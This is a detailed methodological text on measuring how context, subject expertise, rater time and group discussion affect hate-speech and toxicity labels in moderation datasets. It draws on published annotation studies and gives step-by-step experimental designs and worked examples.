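The direction of the flips provides a check that doesn't depend on the coder. If context makes no difference to a tweet, chance should add an abusive label as often as it removes one. Since 199 tweets gained the label and 871 lost it, tweets of this kind can account for at most about 398 flips (twice 199), or 37 per cent. The coder put 35 per cent of the flips in the second and fourth groups, where context was neither needed nor misleading. That is consistent with the maximum, provided that the raters were equally strict in both rounds.

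Context can lead raters to the wrong label by making them sympathise with one side. In Xenos and colleagues' data, one commenter wrote that immigrants had ruined their own country and were coming to do the same here. The reply ended "Or are you just revealing your innate bigotry and racism?" Seventy per cent of the raters who saw only the reply called it toxic, but none of those who also saw the parent comment did. The raters who saw both may have recognised a fair objection, or they may have excused a personal attack because they agreed with it.

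Seeing a hostile parent comment may also lead raters to label a harmless reply toxic. Yue calculated from the same data that replies to toxic comments were 2.5 times as likely to be labelled toxic as other replies when raters saw only the reply, and 3.4 times as likely when they also saw the parent. Either a better understanding of hostile exchanges or a general impression of hostility would produce that increase. The second figure is based on only about 120 toxic replies. Ljubešić and colleagues also raise the possibility that extra material overloads raters and makes them less accurate.

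Agreement statistics cannot show which of these happened. Context raised agreement in the YouTube experiment, but Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, mostly found the opposite. They took 2,520 machine-written posts about women and seven minority groups, and had the language model GPT-4o invent a harmful and a benign conversation around each. Raters labelled the posts without context and then with it. For six of the eight groups, context increased disagreement between raters who belonged to the group and raters who did not.

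A commissioner can use the same pairing to measure how much context sways raters. Some comments deserve the same label in any conversation, such as a plain insult where the guidelines forbid all insults. If raters accept such an insult more often under a hostile parent comment than under a friendly one, the context is influencing them in a way the guidelines do not allow.

### The same raters or different ones

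Yu and colleagues used two separate groups of raters so that nobody judging the target comment alone would remember its parent. But raters differ in strictness, so some labels will change by chance, and the whole result can shift if one group is harsher.

Having the same people label the same comments twice removes those differences. It also fits the definition of reducible error, which compares two labels by one rater. But raters may repeat an answer they remember, or take the new material as a hint to change it. Their hate speech labels also change over time without new information, as Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) discuss in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, so this design also needs a control group. The out-of-context round should come first, because raters can't deliberately forget a conversation they have read.

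The YouTube experiment used the same people in both rounds but gave each person different comments, so differences in overall strictness largely cancel out. Ljubešić and colleagues put the in-context round first so that any benefit from practice would favour the out-of-context labels and work against their hypothesis. But different people judged each comment in the two rounds, so an individual label can still change by chance.

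For most projects, it makes sense to measure the flip rate with different raters and then go back to the original ones. The original raters, who labeled the comments without context, now see the conversation and say whether they stand by their labels. They should also see some of the comments again without the conversation, to show how often they change their minds anyway.

### A sound test, step by step

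1. Fix the guidelines, the voting rule and the main measure before anyone labels anything. Draw the comments at random if the result should apply to everything the platform receives.

2. Assign raters at random from one pool to three panels that work over the same days. Panels A and B see each comment alone, and panel C also sees the conversation. Random assignment guards against the problem in the news-site comparison, where the two sets of labels came from separate projects.

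3. Give all three panels the same odd number of raters, so that ties cannot occur.

4. Treat panel B as the control group. The difference between A and B shows how many labels flip when nothing has changed. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) recommends repeating data collections under similar or different conditions, and a context experiment needs both. AI systems that label comments need the same control. When Yue had the language model Claude Haiku label about 60,000 comments again without any change, 2.4 per cent of its yes-or-no labels came out differently.

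5. Check that panel C has read the context. The labelling tool behind *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018) automatically recorded when raters consulted it. Opening a conversation is not the same as reading it, so a factual question about the parent comment is a useful addition. A and B should answer a similar question about the target, so that all three panels pay equal attention. Rules for excluding careless raters should not depend on how they voted. Yu and colleagues discarded the raters with the lowest estimated competence until alpha reached 0.6. Such estimates depend on how well a rater's answers fit everyone else's, so this can remove someone who noticed what the others missed.

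6. Ask every rater for a short reason. If panel C's raters write that a reply quotes an insult in order to reject it, they have probably understood something that A missed. If they write that the other person started it, the guidelines may need a rule on provocation. Xenos and colleagues asked in one trial whether the parent had been helpful, which is quicker but doesn't show how it helped.

7. Have at least two reviewers judge the flips independently without knowing which panel gave which label. They see the guidelines, the full conversation and the two labels in random order, and may answer that both are defensible. The flips between A and B go into the same pile. Reviewers should see the raters' reasons only after a first verdict, because a reason that mentions the parent comment gives the condition away. A misleading conversation can mislead reviewers too, so they should cite the guideline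 that supports each verdict.

A project that already has ten out-of-context ratings per comment can create a control group without collecting more of them by splitting them at random into two panels of five. This works as long as the in-context raters come from the same pool and period.

### An example with 1,000 comments

Suppose three panels of five label 1,000 random comments, with these invented results:

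| Panels compared | Labels that differ | Toxic label lost | Toxic label gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (both see the comment alone) | 40 | 19 | 21 |
| A and C (C also sees the conversation) | 90 | 60 | 30 |

The flip rate is 9 per cent with context and 4 per cent in the control. The difference of 5 percentage points, or about 50 comments, is the effect of context. If 20 of the comments flipped in both comparisons, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.8 points either way.

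Subtracting one flip rate from the other misses some of the improvement. If raters split evenly on a comment when they see it alone but all agree when they see the conversation, panels A and B will differ on it half the time, and so will A and C. The comment adds nothing to the gap between the two flip rates, even though context resolved the raters' disagreement.

The blind review identifies changed labels that are not corrections. Suppose the reviewers prefer C's label for 60 of the 90 context flips, prefer A's for 18 and accept either for 12. Context has corrected 60 labels and made 18 worse, a net gain of 42. For the 40 control flips, the reviewers should prefer A's label about as often as B's, since both panels had the same information. If they clearly favour one panel, something other than context differed between the panels, and the net gain of 42 can't yet be attributed to context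 alone.

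## Choosing raters who know the subject

A rater can read a whole conversation and still misunderstand it for lack of background knowledge. For example, someone who has never heard of Jerry Sandusky won't see why a tweet mocks the Penn State trustee. A subject expert, who knows the topic from training or from living in the community concerned, might see why at once. But experts are scarce and expensive, and they also disagree with each other, so it helps to work out which knowledge a project lacks before hiring anyone.

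| Kind of knowledge | Something a rater may not know |
|---|---|
| Slang and dialect | In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday" |
| Local people and events | The faces in a drawing belong to murdered local rappers |
| Coded hate terms | Neo-Nazis use the number 88 to mean "Heil Hitler" |
| Law | A tweet can be grounds for a defamation claim without being hate speech |
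| The platform's policy | "The Burmese military is corrupt!" breaks no rule that protects only ethnic, religious and similar groups |

People who have one kind of knowledge often lack the others. A lawyer may not know the slang, and a lifelong resident of a neighbourhood may never have read the platform's policy. Suppliers and researchers call all of these people "experts", so a commissioner should ask which kind of knowledge the raters have.

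### Local knowledge in Chicago

Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, compared two pairs of raters on 1,851 tweets with images. The tweets came from the online network of a teenage gang member in Chicago who died in 2014. The raters marked whether each tweet showed aggression, loss or substance use.

One pair of raters were subject experts, a man in his early twenties and a woman in her late twenties, both African American and based in Chicago. A local violence prevention organisation, where the woman was an outreach worker, picked them for their knowledge of the area's language and gang activity. The other pair, one African American and one white, were master's students in social work who had worked with young people of colour.

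The students trained for about two weeks. They learned about local geography, gang rivalries and past violence, then spent a week reading the profiles, posts and photos of 20 users from the dataset. After that they labelled 100 practice posts, and an experienced rater reviewed their mistakes. They also learned a procedure called Contextual Analysis of Social Media, in which the rater writes down a basic interpretation of the post, then looks for clues in the post, its author, the author's friends and the wider community before choosing a label. The experts learned how to use the software but received no definitions of the three labels, because the researchers wanted to find out how people from the community would define them.

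In interviews, the experts explained what they had seen in some of the images. One recognised a handmade card as the kind people make in prison and send home, and had marked the tweet as loss. Both recognised drawn faces as those of well-known local rappers who had been killed. They thought a house with people queuing outside was a place to buy drugs. They could also tell "throwing up" a gang's hand sign, which shows loyalty to the gang, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect.

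The table gives the correlations between the raters' labels.

| Label | Between the students | Between the experts | Students against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Loss | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Substance use | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The trained students matched the experts about as well as the experts matched each other on loss and substance use, but not on aggression. The students agreed with each other about aggression more often than the experts did (on 94 per cent of tweets against 87 per cent), but only because they rarely used the label. One student marked 2.9 per cent of tweets as aggressive and the other 4.8 per cent, while the experts marked 13.4 and 20.3 per cent. These figures imply that both experts marked 43 per cent of the tweets that at least one of them marked as aggressive, compared with 15 per cent for the students.

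Hand gestures account for much of the disagreement between the two pairs. They disagreed about aggression on roughly 42 per cent of the 572 tweets that showed a hand gesture, compared with 9 per cent of the rest. A gesture did not make either student significantly more likely to mark a tweet as aggressive. Patton and colleagues point out that adding more non-expert raters would probably not have exposed the problem.

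The differences may not all have been mistakes by the students. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have marked more aggression because missing a real threat could cost the life of someone they knew, and that the students may have held back for fear of reinforcing stereotypes about young Black people. Neither reason concerns the ability to recognise a hand sign. The two pairs also worked from different instructions, so their labels could differ even if they knew the same things. When a joint was visible and the pairs disagreed about substance use, the students were almost always the ones who had applied the label. Presumably the experts saw the joint too but didn't think it was enough to justify the label.

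In the interviews, the experts also admitted sometimes choosing the wrong label by accident, which the researchers attributed to the time spent on each post. On average, the experts finished the whole dataset within 48 hours of receiving it. Expert work needs some repeat labelling and quality checks, as other raters' work does.

### When an expert changes the answer

Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, asked feminist and anti-racist activists to label 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither, and then had crowd workers label the same tweets. The activists put 15 per cent of the tweets in one of the three hate categories, while the crowd's majority vote put 26 per cent there. If the activists were right, at least two in five of the crowd's hate labels were wrong. The biggest relative difference was for racism alone, which the crowd reported about four times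 as often as the activists did.

Kappa between the activists and the crowd majority was only 0.34, but it rose to 0.70 on tweets where the crowd workers were unanimous. Waseem suggests saving experts' time by asking them mainly about the tweets crowd workers disagree on. Unanimous tweets are probably easier for everyone, though, so the 0.70 is little evidence of how well crowd workers label hard ones.

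Two features of the design also affect the comparison. Only the activists could skip tweets they were unsure about, and the crowd workers never saw those tweets. Waseem describes giving the activists written tests for racism and sexism, but doesn't say whether the crowd workers had the same tests. If they didn't, some of the difference comes from the instructions, and giving the crowd workers the same tests would remove that part without the need to hire activists.

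In a more recent comparison, an expert changed much less. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, collected comments from the TikTok accounts of German political parties and had crowd workers judge whether they were hostile to immigrants. An independent expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers:

| Comments | Number | Expert matched the crowd majority |
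|---|---|---|
| Crowd unanimous | 81 | 96.3% |
| Crowd split | 39 | 71.8% |
| All | 120 | 88.3% |

The expert disagreed with the crowd's majority on 14 comments, and the crowd raters had disagreed among themselves on 11 of those. An expert who checked only the comments that divided the crowd, a third of the sample, would have found those 11.

The six crowd workers all lived in Germany and had passed a qualification round. Most of them probably knew enough about German immigration politics to follow the comments, which may be why this expert changed so little when the activists had changed so much. The result comes from one expert and one topic, and it doesn't show that the answers the expert and the crowd shared were right. The expert worked under some of the same limits as the crowd, and even with knowledge of the subject, noted for some comments that the link to immigrants was impossible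 to establish without the video.

### Rising agreement in Myanmar

For *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2022), Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues hired eight native Burmese speakers living in Myanmar to look for hate speech on Facebook ahead of the 2020 election. The researchers interviewed applicants about their knowledge of politics but did not require experience with hate speech. After a 90-minute training session, the raters worked in pairs. Both members of a pair labelled the same 100 posts separately, then discussed their disagreements on a call with the trainer. Over four rounds, average agreement within pairs rose from 68.75 to 93 per cent.

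That looks like a large improvement, but the number of posts they called hate speech fell at the same time, which raises chance agreement. The published counts of each rater's labels make it possible to work out by how much:

| Round | Labels that were "hate speech" | Agreement within pairs | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 68.75% | 59% |
| 4 | 5% | 93% | 90% |

Calculated from these averages, kappa rose only from about 0.24 to 0.31. Most of the improvement in raw agreement came from raters using the hate label less often. Nkemelu and colleagues chose raw agreement because kappa can be very low for rare categories, but reporting both measures, with the share of "yes" labels in each round, would have let readers see why agreement rose.

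The change may still have been an improvement. In the first round, one rater labelled 76 posts out of 100 as hate speech and another labelled 10. The researchers had shuffled the posts, so one batch is unlikely to have contained that much more hate speech than another. By the fourth round no rater labelled more than 12 that way, which suggests that the raters had settled on a narrower reading of the guidelines. That reading may not be the right one, because two people who talk after every round will come to agree even if one has persuaded the other of something false. The researchers recognised this danger and had the trainer confirm each pair's results, but that check depends on the trainer's own judgment. A better check would be to give the raters, before and after the discussions, a set of posts that other local experts had labelled independently.

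### Three legal experts and three laws

Experts can also disagree when there is a written law to apply. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues took 100 English tweets that an earlier project had labelled hateful towards immigrants or women. Three people with legal or criminological training, one of them a doctoral candidate in criminal law, judged whether each tweet was open to prosecution under the laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom.

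| Law | Average kappa between pairs of experts | All three said yes | All three said no | Experts split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0.19 | 4 | 48 | 48 |
| Italy | 0.42 | 9 | 58 | 33 |
| United Kingdom | 0.43 | 8 | 59 | 33 |

The experts agreed that roughly half or more of the 100 tweets were lawful, even though all of them were supposed to be hateful. A crowd's label for hate speech is therefore a poor guide to what is illegal. Legality is also a poor guide to what breaks a platform's rules, because a platform can ban far more than the law does.

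One of the tweets that divided the experts was "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two experts thought that a call for deportation did not necessarily have a racial motive. The third considered the date, the political climate and the planned wall on the border between the United States and Mexico, and concluded that the tweet could be prosecuted. Korre and colleagues say that neither reading is necessarily wrong and that the guidelines should have specified whether experts could use such context. Whoever commissions the labels could settle that with one sentence in the instructions, so this case is not an irreducible difference of legal opinion.

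The experts also had to judge whether a tweet would incite violence, and they did not see the conversation around it, so some of their disagreement may come from missing context. They had also studied different subjects, and probably none of them knew all three legal systems equally well.

Each expert spent about three hours studying the laws and seven hours judging the tweets, or around four minutes per tweet. That pace is feasible for a small test set but not for the tens of thousands of comments a classifier may need for training.

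### Members of the group concerned

Many projects look for expertise by recruiting ingroup raters, people who belong to the group that a comment is about. Suvarna and colleagues had three ingroup and three outgroup raters label each post in the ModelCitizens data, drawing the raters from 828 people in the United States. The ingroup and outgroup final labels differed for 27.5 per cent of posts.

Part of the 27.5 per cent is chance variation, which would occur between any two panels of three raters. Suvarna and colleagues didn't compare ingroup panels with each other, so it is unclear how much comes from group membership. Membership does seem to matter, because the ratings differed in consistent directions. Outgroup raters were harsher than ingroup raters on posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and more lenient on posts about Asian people.

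The ingroup labels are probably better informed. The instructions asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it targeted. That is partly a factual question, and someone who belongs to the group has heard such remarks before and knows how friends and relatives react to them, while an outgroup rater has to guess. Suvarna and colleagues treat the ingroup labels as the standard and describe the differences as harm that outgroup raters missed or exaggerated.

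The opposing view is that members of a group judge from a different standpoint. Insults hurt them and a strict moderator may delete their own posts, so they have reasons to judge a post differently even if everyone understands it equally well. Outgroup raters may be harsh out of caution, and Suvarna and colleagues suggest that heightened sensitivity towards some groups in the United States leads outsiders to overestimate harm. A language model wrote the posts in this dataset, so ingroup raters could not have recognised a real author's meaning or local references, though knowledge of stereotypes could still have helped them.

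Adding an invented conversation as context widened the gap between ingroup and outgroup raters for six of the groups and narrowed it only for posts about Asian and Black people. If outgroup raters had lacked only the information in the conversation, the gap would probably have narrowed for every group. But the conversation may also have helped ingroup raters notice things that outgroup raters still missed, in which case a wider gap would be a sign of the ingroup raters' knowledge.

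*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) found that political leanings and sexist attitudes also significantly affected how closely 109 crowd workers' labels for sexist tweets agreed with experts' labels. A rater who often disagrees with experts may therefore understand the tweets but object to fewer of them than the experts do.

Members of the same group also disagree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied reclaimed slurs by recruiting Black, LGBTQ+ and female raters through professional networks for people in AI. Each rater chose one slur used against a group they belonged to and judged 100 posts containing it. Between six and nine people completed the task for each slur. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 or lower for every slur on every question, including whether the use was derogatory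 and whether a moderation system should report it.

Chance and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects lived experience and is neither noise nor error. Their evidence supports the claim about lived experience better than the claim that there was no noise or error, since several of their examples involve missing knowledge. Two raters gave opposite labels to a tweet about people wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé, who has an album called *Lemonade*, and the other thought it was nonsense. Some posts used a slur for gay men to mean a cigarette, as British speakers do. The raters also received no training and could not see the profile, the conversation or any information about who had written the post. Some of the disagreement would surely remain if they had all of these, but nobody has measured how much.

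These results are a reason for commissioners to hire several ingroup raters and not to treat any one of them as the group's representative. Two ingroup panels are better than one because the difference between them shows how much members of the group disagree. It also helps to budget for dropouts, since only 21 of the 54 people who signed up for the study of slurs finished the labelling task. Some of those who finished left posts blank because they didn't want to judge slurs against groups they did not belong to.

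### Cheaper substitutes

Two weeks of training brought the Chicago students close to the experts on loss and substance use but left them far from the experts on aggression. A short definition helps much less. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Roß, Rist and colleagues (2016) showed a definition of hate speech to one of two groups of internet users before both groups labelled messages about the European refugee crisis. They concluded that reliable labels would need much better definitions and guidelines.

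Splitting a question can help raters apply a distinction that an expert would make automatically. In a pilot for the TikTok study, ten crowd workers answered a single question about whether comments were anti-immigrant, and kappa was only 0.175. Hakimi and colleagues then asked first whether a comment mentioned immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed the people negatively. Alpha for the resulting label was between 0.43 and 0.49. The split may not explain all of the improvement, because different raters answered the new questions and the researchers had removed one of these raters partly for disagreeing with the rest.

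An expert can also improve the instructions once instead of judging every comment. This takes little of the expert's time and benefits every later label. Lawyers in Yangon, Myanmar, reviewed the guidelines and asked for a complete list of protected characteristics instead of a few examples. They also wanted a clearer rule on politicians that would allow attacks on a politician's decisions but not on their religion.

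A glossary of slang and hate terms helps when a rater doesn't recognise a word. The Chicago students disagreed partly because they sometimes misread "asl", which meant "as hell" in these tweets. A glossary entry would have prevented that. But in the Myanmar project, three local experts reviewed 128 Burmese terms from an online database and rejected 56 that depended too much on context and would have brought in many harmless posts. Only two of the remaining 72 exactly matched terms on a local organisation's list of 88, so neither list was close to complete. New terms also appeared quickly as the news changed. A glossary should therefore give a word's harmless meanings as well as its hateful ones, and someone local has to keep it up to date.

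**Dialect cues.** Instead of hiring raters who speak a dialect, a project can tell its raters that a comment may be written in one. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested this with 1,351 tweets. One group of crowd workers saw only the tweet. Another group also saw which dialect a program had detected, and a further group received a prompt to think about the author's likely race. These are the results for tweets in African American English:

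| What raters saw | "Could be offensive to anyone": yes | "Offensive to you": yes |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

When Sap and colleagues converted the answers, including "maybe", into average scores, both cues significantly lowered the scores for the first question, but only the cue about race significantly lowered them for the second.

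The fall doesn't necessarily mean that the labels became more accurate. Raters who don't know the dialect often mistake ordinary phrases for insults, but the cue didn't explain what any phrase meant, and nobody who spoke the dialect checked the changed labels. Three quarters of the raters were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that wanting not to seem prejudiced may have influenced the raters' answers. If raters became more lenient towards real abuse as well as harmless slang, the cue corrected some errors and introduced others. A project that uses such cues should include some plainly abusive comments in the same dialect and check that raters still catch them.

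Under escalation, ordinary raters label everything and pass selected comments to an expert. Judging by the TikTok figures, this seems to work well when the raters disagree about the comments they find hard. It fails when none of them realizes there is anything to be unsure about. In Chicago, at least one expert saw aggression in about 330 tweets where neither student did. Escalating only the tweets on which the students disagreed would have sent none of these to an expert. The estimate of 330 assumes that the researchers counted a tweet as aggressive if either member of a pair labeled it that way, which fits their percentages.

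Escalation therefore needs other triggers. Raters should have a button for "I don't understand this". Waseem gave the activists a version of this, an option to skip, but did not give it to the crowd. Experts can list features that should always send a comment to them, such as hand signs or particular terms. They should also label a random sample of the comments that the crowd found easy, because that is the only way to find out what the whole crowd is missing.

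### Stating the missing fact

When an expert and an ordinary rater disagree, the expert may know something the other rater doesn't, or may object to different things. A direct way to find out which is to tell the ordinary rater the missing fact and ask for a new label.

Suppose a student labels a photo of a hand gesture harmless and a local expert labels it aggressive. The expert explains that the person is throwing down a rival gang's sign, which is a mark of disrespect. If the student then changes the label to aggressive, the original label was a reducible error. If the student answers that disrespect alone is not aggression, the two have the same information but disagree about what counts as aggressive.

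A full test takes a little more care:

1. Collect comments on which experts and ordinary raters disagree, and make sure that both have the same guidelines.

2. Ask the expert for a reason, and separate the fact from the verdict. "These are local rappers who were killed" is a fact that the rater can use. "This is obviously a post about grief" gives away the answer.

3. Have another expert confirm the fact without seeing the label, since experts can be wrong about facts too.

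4. Return the comments to the raters who first labelled them. A random half come with the relevant fact and the other half with a true but irrelevant one of similar length. Any new information hints that the first label was wrong, and the irrelevant facts show how often that hint alone changes an answer.

5. Add some comments on which the expert and the rater had agreed, so that a new fact doesn't always mean a dispute.

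Suppose raters review 200 disputed comments, 100 with a relevant fact and 100 with an irrelevant one. They switch to the expert's label on 48 comments in the first group and 9 in the second. The difference, about 39 changes per 100 disputes, is the effect of the relevant facts themselves. A project with that result would gain a lot from better briefings. If the two numbers were 12 and 9, briefing raters on these facts would change very little.

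A rater who doesn't change the label may still lack knowledge, because some expertise, such as knowing when a phrase in a dialect is affectionate, is hard to put into one sentence. It therefore helps to ask the expert the reverse question, "Would you still call this aggressive if the gesture were an ordinary greeting?" If the answer is yes, the gesture was not the reason for the label.

None of the studies described here carried out the whole test. Patton and colleagues used the interviews to explain the disagreements, but they do not report how many labels the students would have changed after hearing the explanations. Chance and colleagues came closest in their study of reclaimed slurs. They asked each rater whether a post should be reported if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and then whether it should be if the author did not. For the slurs against Black and gay people,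 raters tended to be more willing to report the post when they assumed an outsider had written it, so it is worth telling raters who wrote such posts whenever the project knows. But asking both questions about the same post encourages raters to give different answers, and showing each rater only one version would be a fairer test.

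## Giving raters time and a chance to discuss

In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023), 109 crowd workers took 14.3 seconds on average to decide whether a tweet was hate speech, or about 250 tweets an hour. When they then labelled other tweets with five kinds of hate speech to choose from instead of one, the average rose to only 15.2 seconds.

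The workers' labels often differed from those of the researchers' experts. Only half of the workers' yes-or-no labels were "hate speech" on tweets that the experts considered hate speech, compared with 28 per cent on the remaining tweets. Haste may explain some of this, but the experts had other advantages. Two of them labelled every tweet independently, and a specialist in discrimination and media law then discussed the conflicts with them. The workers all labelled alone and at their own pace, so the results don't show how many labels a slower reading would have changed.

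Raters paid a fixed amount per comment earn more per hour by going faster, so a commissioner who wants slow reading has to pay for the time. Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other crowd workers, all of whom did the work mainly for the income. Some worried that a client would refuse to pay for labels that departed from the instructions. Professional moderators work under different arrangements, so a commissioner may want to ask a supplier about their actual pace and quotas.

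"More time" can mean three different things:

| Kind of extra time | What the rater gets | Evidence on moderation labels |
|---|---|---|
| Slower reading | Longer to think before the first label | Records of how long raters took |
| A second look alone | A chance to reconsider without new information | Repeat labelling |
| Discussion | Other people's reasons and a second look | Several projects without a control group |

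The controlled experiments described below all used labelling tasks other than content moderation. They are still useful because some of those tasks had known answers, so the researchers could check whether changing a label corrected it.

### What time records can show

For *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024), nine trained students labelled 2,400 Reddit sentences about autism as ableist or not, with the neighbouring sentences in view. Raters who took longer to complete the task agreed less with the others (R = −0.644). The slower raters may have been more careful or more confused.

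All nine students attended the same orientation session, and those who labelled the sentences straight afterwards agreed more, presumably because they remembered it better. Rizvi and colleagues do not attribute the lower agreement among the others to slow reading. The work was spread over four weeks, so completion time is probably a poor measure of how long anyone spent on a sentence.

Other explanations fit the same figure. A careful rater may take longer and notice things that the others miss. The students could also go back and revise earlier labels as their understanding changed, which takes time and can move a label away from everyone else's. Because each group of three labelled a different set of 800 sentences, a harder set could have caused both slow work and disagreement. The reported p-value of 0.0096 is also puzzling, because it is what 15 data points would give, while one point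 for each of the nine raters would give about 0.06.

Recording the time of every label allows closer checks. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) did this in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, while three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement between the students, measured by free-marginal kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The task wasn't content moderation, but many moderation datasets are also labelled by a few people working for weeks.

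The researchers looked for signs that the students had stopped thinking about each tweet, such as long runs of identical labels. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and two of the three students produced more runs of at least five identical labels.

Longer runs can also occur because the tweets have changed. If a rater gives each label with a fixed probability and the tweets come in random order, the average run length is:

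1 / (1 − sum of the squared label shares)

With the label shares of the whole Setswana dataset, this gives an average run of about 1.6 identical labels. A batch that was 60 per cent neutral, 30 per cent negative and 10 per cent positive would give about 1.9, even if the raters considered every tweet carefully. Long runs are normal in moderation data, where most comments are harmless. A rater who calls 8 per cent of comments toxic would have an average run of 6.8. A commissioner should therefore compare each rater's average run with the one expected from that rater's own label shares, and hide some comments with known answers in the later batches.

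Abdulmumin and colleagues learned very little from labeling speed. The students' median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but they spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the ones they agreed about. Extra time could still help. People probably spend longer on difficult tweets, which could hide any benefit of reading slowly.

The time between the students' labels mattered far more. When all three labelled a tweet within the same minute, kappa was 0.98. It was 0.80 when the labels came up to an hour apart and 0.65 when they came more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues think this is because people working at the same time have similar energy and interpret borderline tweets similarly. But neither would change much within an hour. Three students who label the same tweet in the same minute may well be sitting together, and talking to each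 other would produce the same near-perfect agreement, even though the software hid their labels. Before accepting such agreement as a sign of quality, a commissioner should find out whether the raters conferred.

### A controlled experiment on discussion

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), 316 American crowd workers discussed texts they had labelled differently. One task was to decide whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, using 40 reviews chosen because five earlier raters had split three to two. The other was to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. This task used 40 sentences, and official guidelines provided known answers for 25 of them.

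The procedure had four stages, which started an hour apart and took about 15 minutes each:

1. Workers labelled ten texts alone. They rated their confidence, highlighted evidence and predicted whether other people would agree. Those who expected disagreement chose reasons from a list of six: an unclear definition, missing context, contradictory evidence, details that are easy to miss, a need for expertise, or personal taste.

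2. The software formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two about a text. Each member had to explain their label in a text chat, under a made-up name.

3. The group discussed the text again, with at least one new comment from everyone. Each member then voted privately for one of the labels or for "irresolvable", and chose from the list of reasons again.

4. Workers saw the final votes and wrote why they thought the disagreement had or hadn't ended.

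Workers with few disputes got extra texts to label, so nobody could save effort by guessing what the others would say. After some people dropped out, 206 groups of three and 102 pairs remained.

In a study by Schaekermann and colleagues, only the workers who discussed their disagreements became significantly more accurate on the 25 sentences with known answers. In one control group, 24 workers reviewed their labels alone. In another, 26 workers also learned who had disagreed with them but could not discuss it.

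This is the best evidence that a second look is not enough, though the control groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. The accuracy scores also left out every "irresolvable" vote, and this would have inflated the scores if workers chose that option for sentences they would otherwise have got wrong. The sarcastic reviews had no known answers, so it is unclear whether discussion improved those labels.

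A disagreement counted as resolved if everyone in the group ended up with the same label. Disagreements about sarcasm were slightly more likely to be resolved than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Groups were less likely to resolve a disagreement when members attributed it to personal taste, an unclear definition or contradictory evidence.

Groups that cited missing context from the preset reasons were more likely to settle on the right answer, while groups that cited a need for expertise were more likely to settle on the wrong one. Under the rules, workers could use only what the sentence stated, so someone who had filled a gap with a guess could learn from the others that this wasn't allowed. The share of workers citing missing context on this task fell from 49 to 24 per cent after discussion. But discussion can't supply expertise that nobody in the group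 has.

Schaekermann and colleagues also concluded that their procedure discouraged groupthink, the tendency to go along with the group. Of 136 groups that started two against one, about half (either 63 or 73, based on their test statistic) ended with everyone choosing the original majority's label. But this doesn't show how strongly people conformed, because the other half includes both groups that adopted the minority's label and groups that stayed divided. If nearly all of them stayed divided, the majority almost always won when a group did agree.

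### Written arguments and live discussion

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) had earlier tried a cheaper exchange with no conversation. Crowd workers judged whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place, wrote down their reasons, then read an argument for the opposite answer and could change their minds. Under the task's strict rules, for instance, holding national office proved that someone had lived in the country, but working in a city didn't prove they had lived there.

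Workers who only gave an answer were right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for workers who went through all the steps. The second group was already right 66 per cent of the time before reading any counter-argument. Having to write down a reason may make people check their answer, although Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that less able workers had left the longer task. If the effect is real, it is useful for moderation, because a rater can write a one-sentence reason without waiting for anybody else.

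Arguments can also mislead workers. The 71 per cent came from a test in which workers read arguments by the most accurate members of an earlier group. In an early version of the system, almost as many workers gave up a right answer after reading a bad argument as gave up a wrong answer after reading a good one. Workers changed their answer 46 per cent of the time after reading arguments written by the researchers, compared with 20 per cent for arguments by other workers, but the changes were no more likely to be corrections.

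In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) compared this kind of written exchange with live discussion in pairs. They trained workers to recognise a good argument and gave each rule a short name for them to cite. A worker could discuss the same question with several partners in turn, so one person with the right answer could convince the rest.

| | Reading a counter-argument | Live discussion |
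|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 6.8 percentage points | 16.7 percentage points |
| Average time for each exchange | 14 seconds | 225 seconds |
| Exchanges per worker | 16.8 | 7.7 |
| Questions per worker | 23 | 7 or 8 |

Live discussion produced the larger gain but took much longer. Based on these figures, each additional correct answer took roughly 22 minutes of a worker's time with live discussion, compared with two and a half minutes when workers read a counter-argument. Much of the 22 minutes was spent waiting for a partner to reply, and the two and a half minutes leave out the time other workers spent writing the arguments. Even so, it makes sense to try written counter-arguments first and keep live discussion for the disputes that remain.

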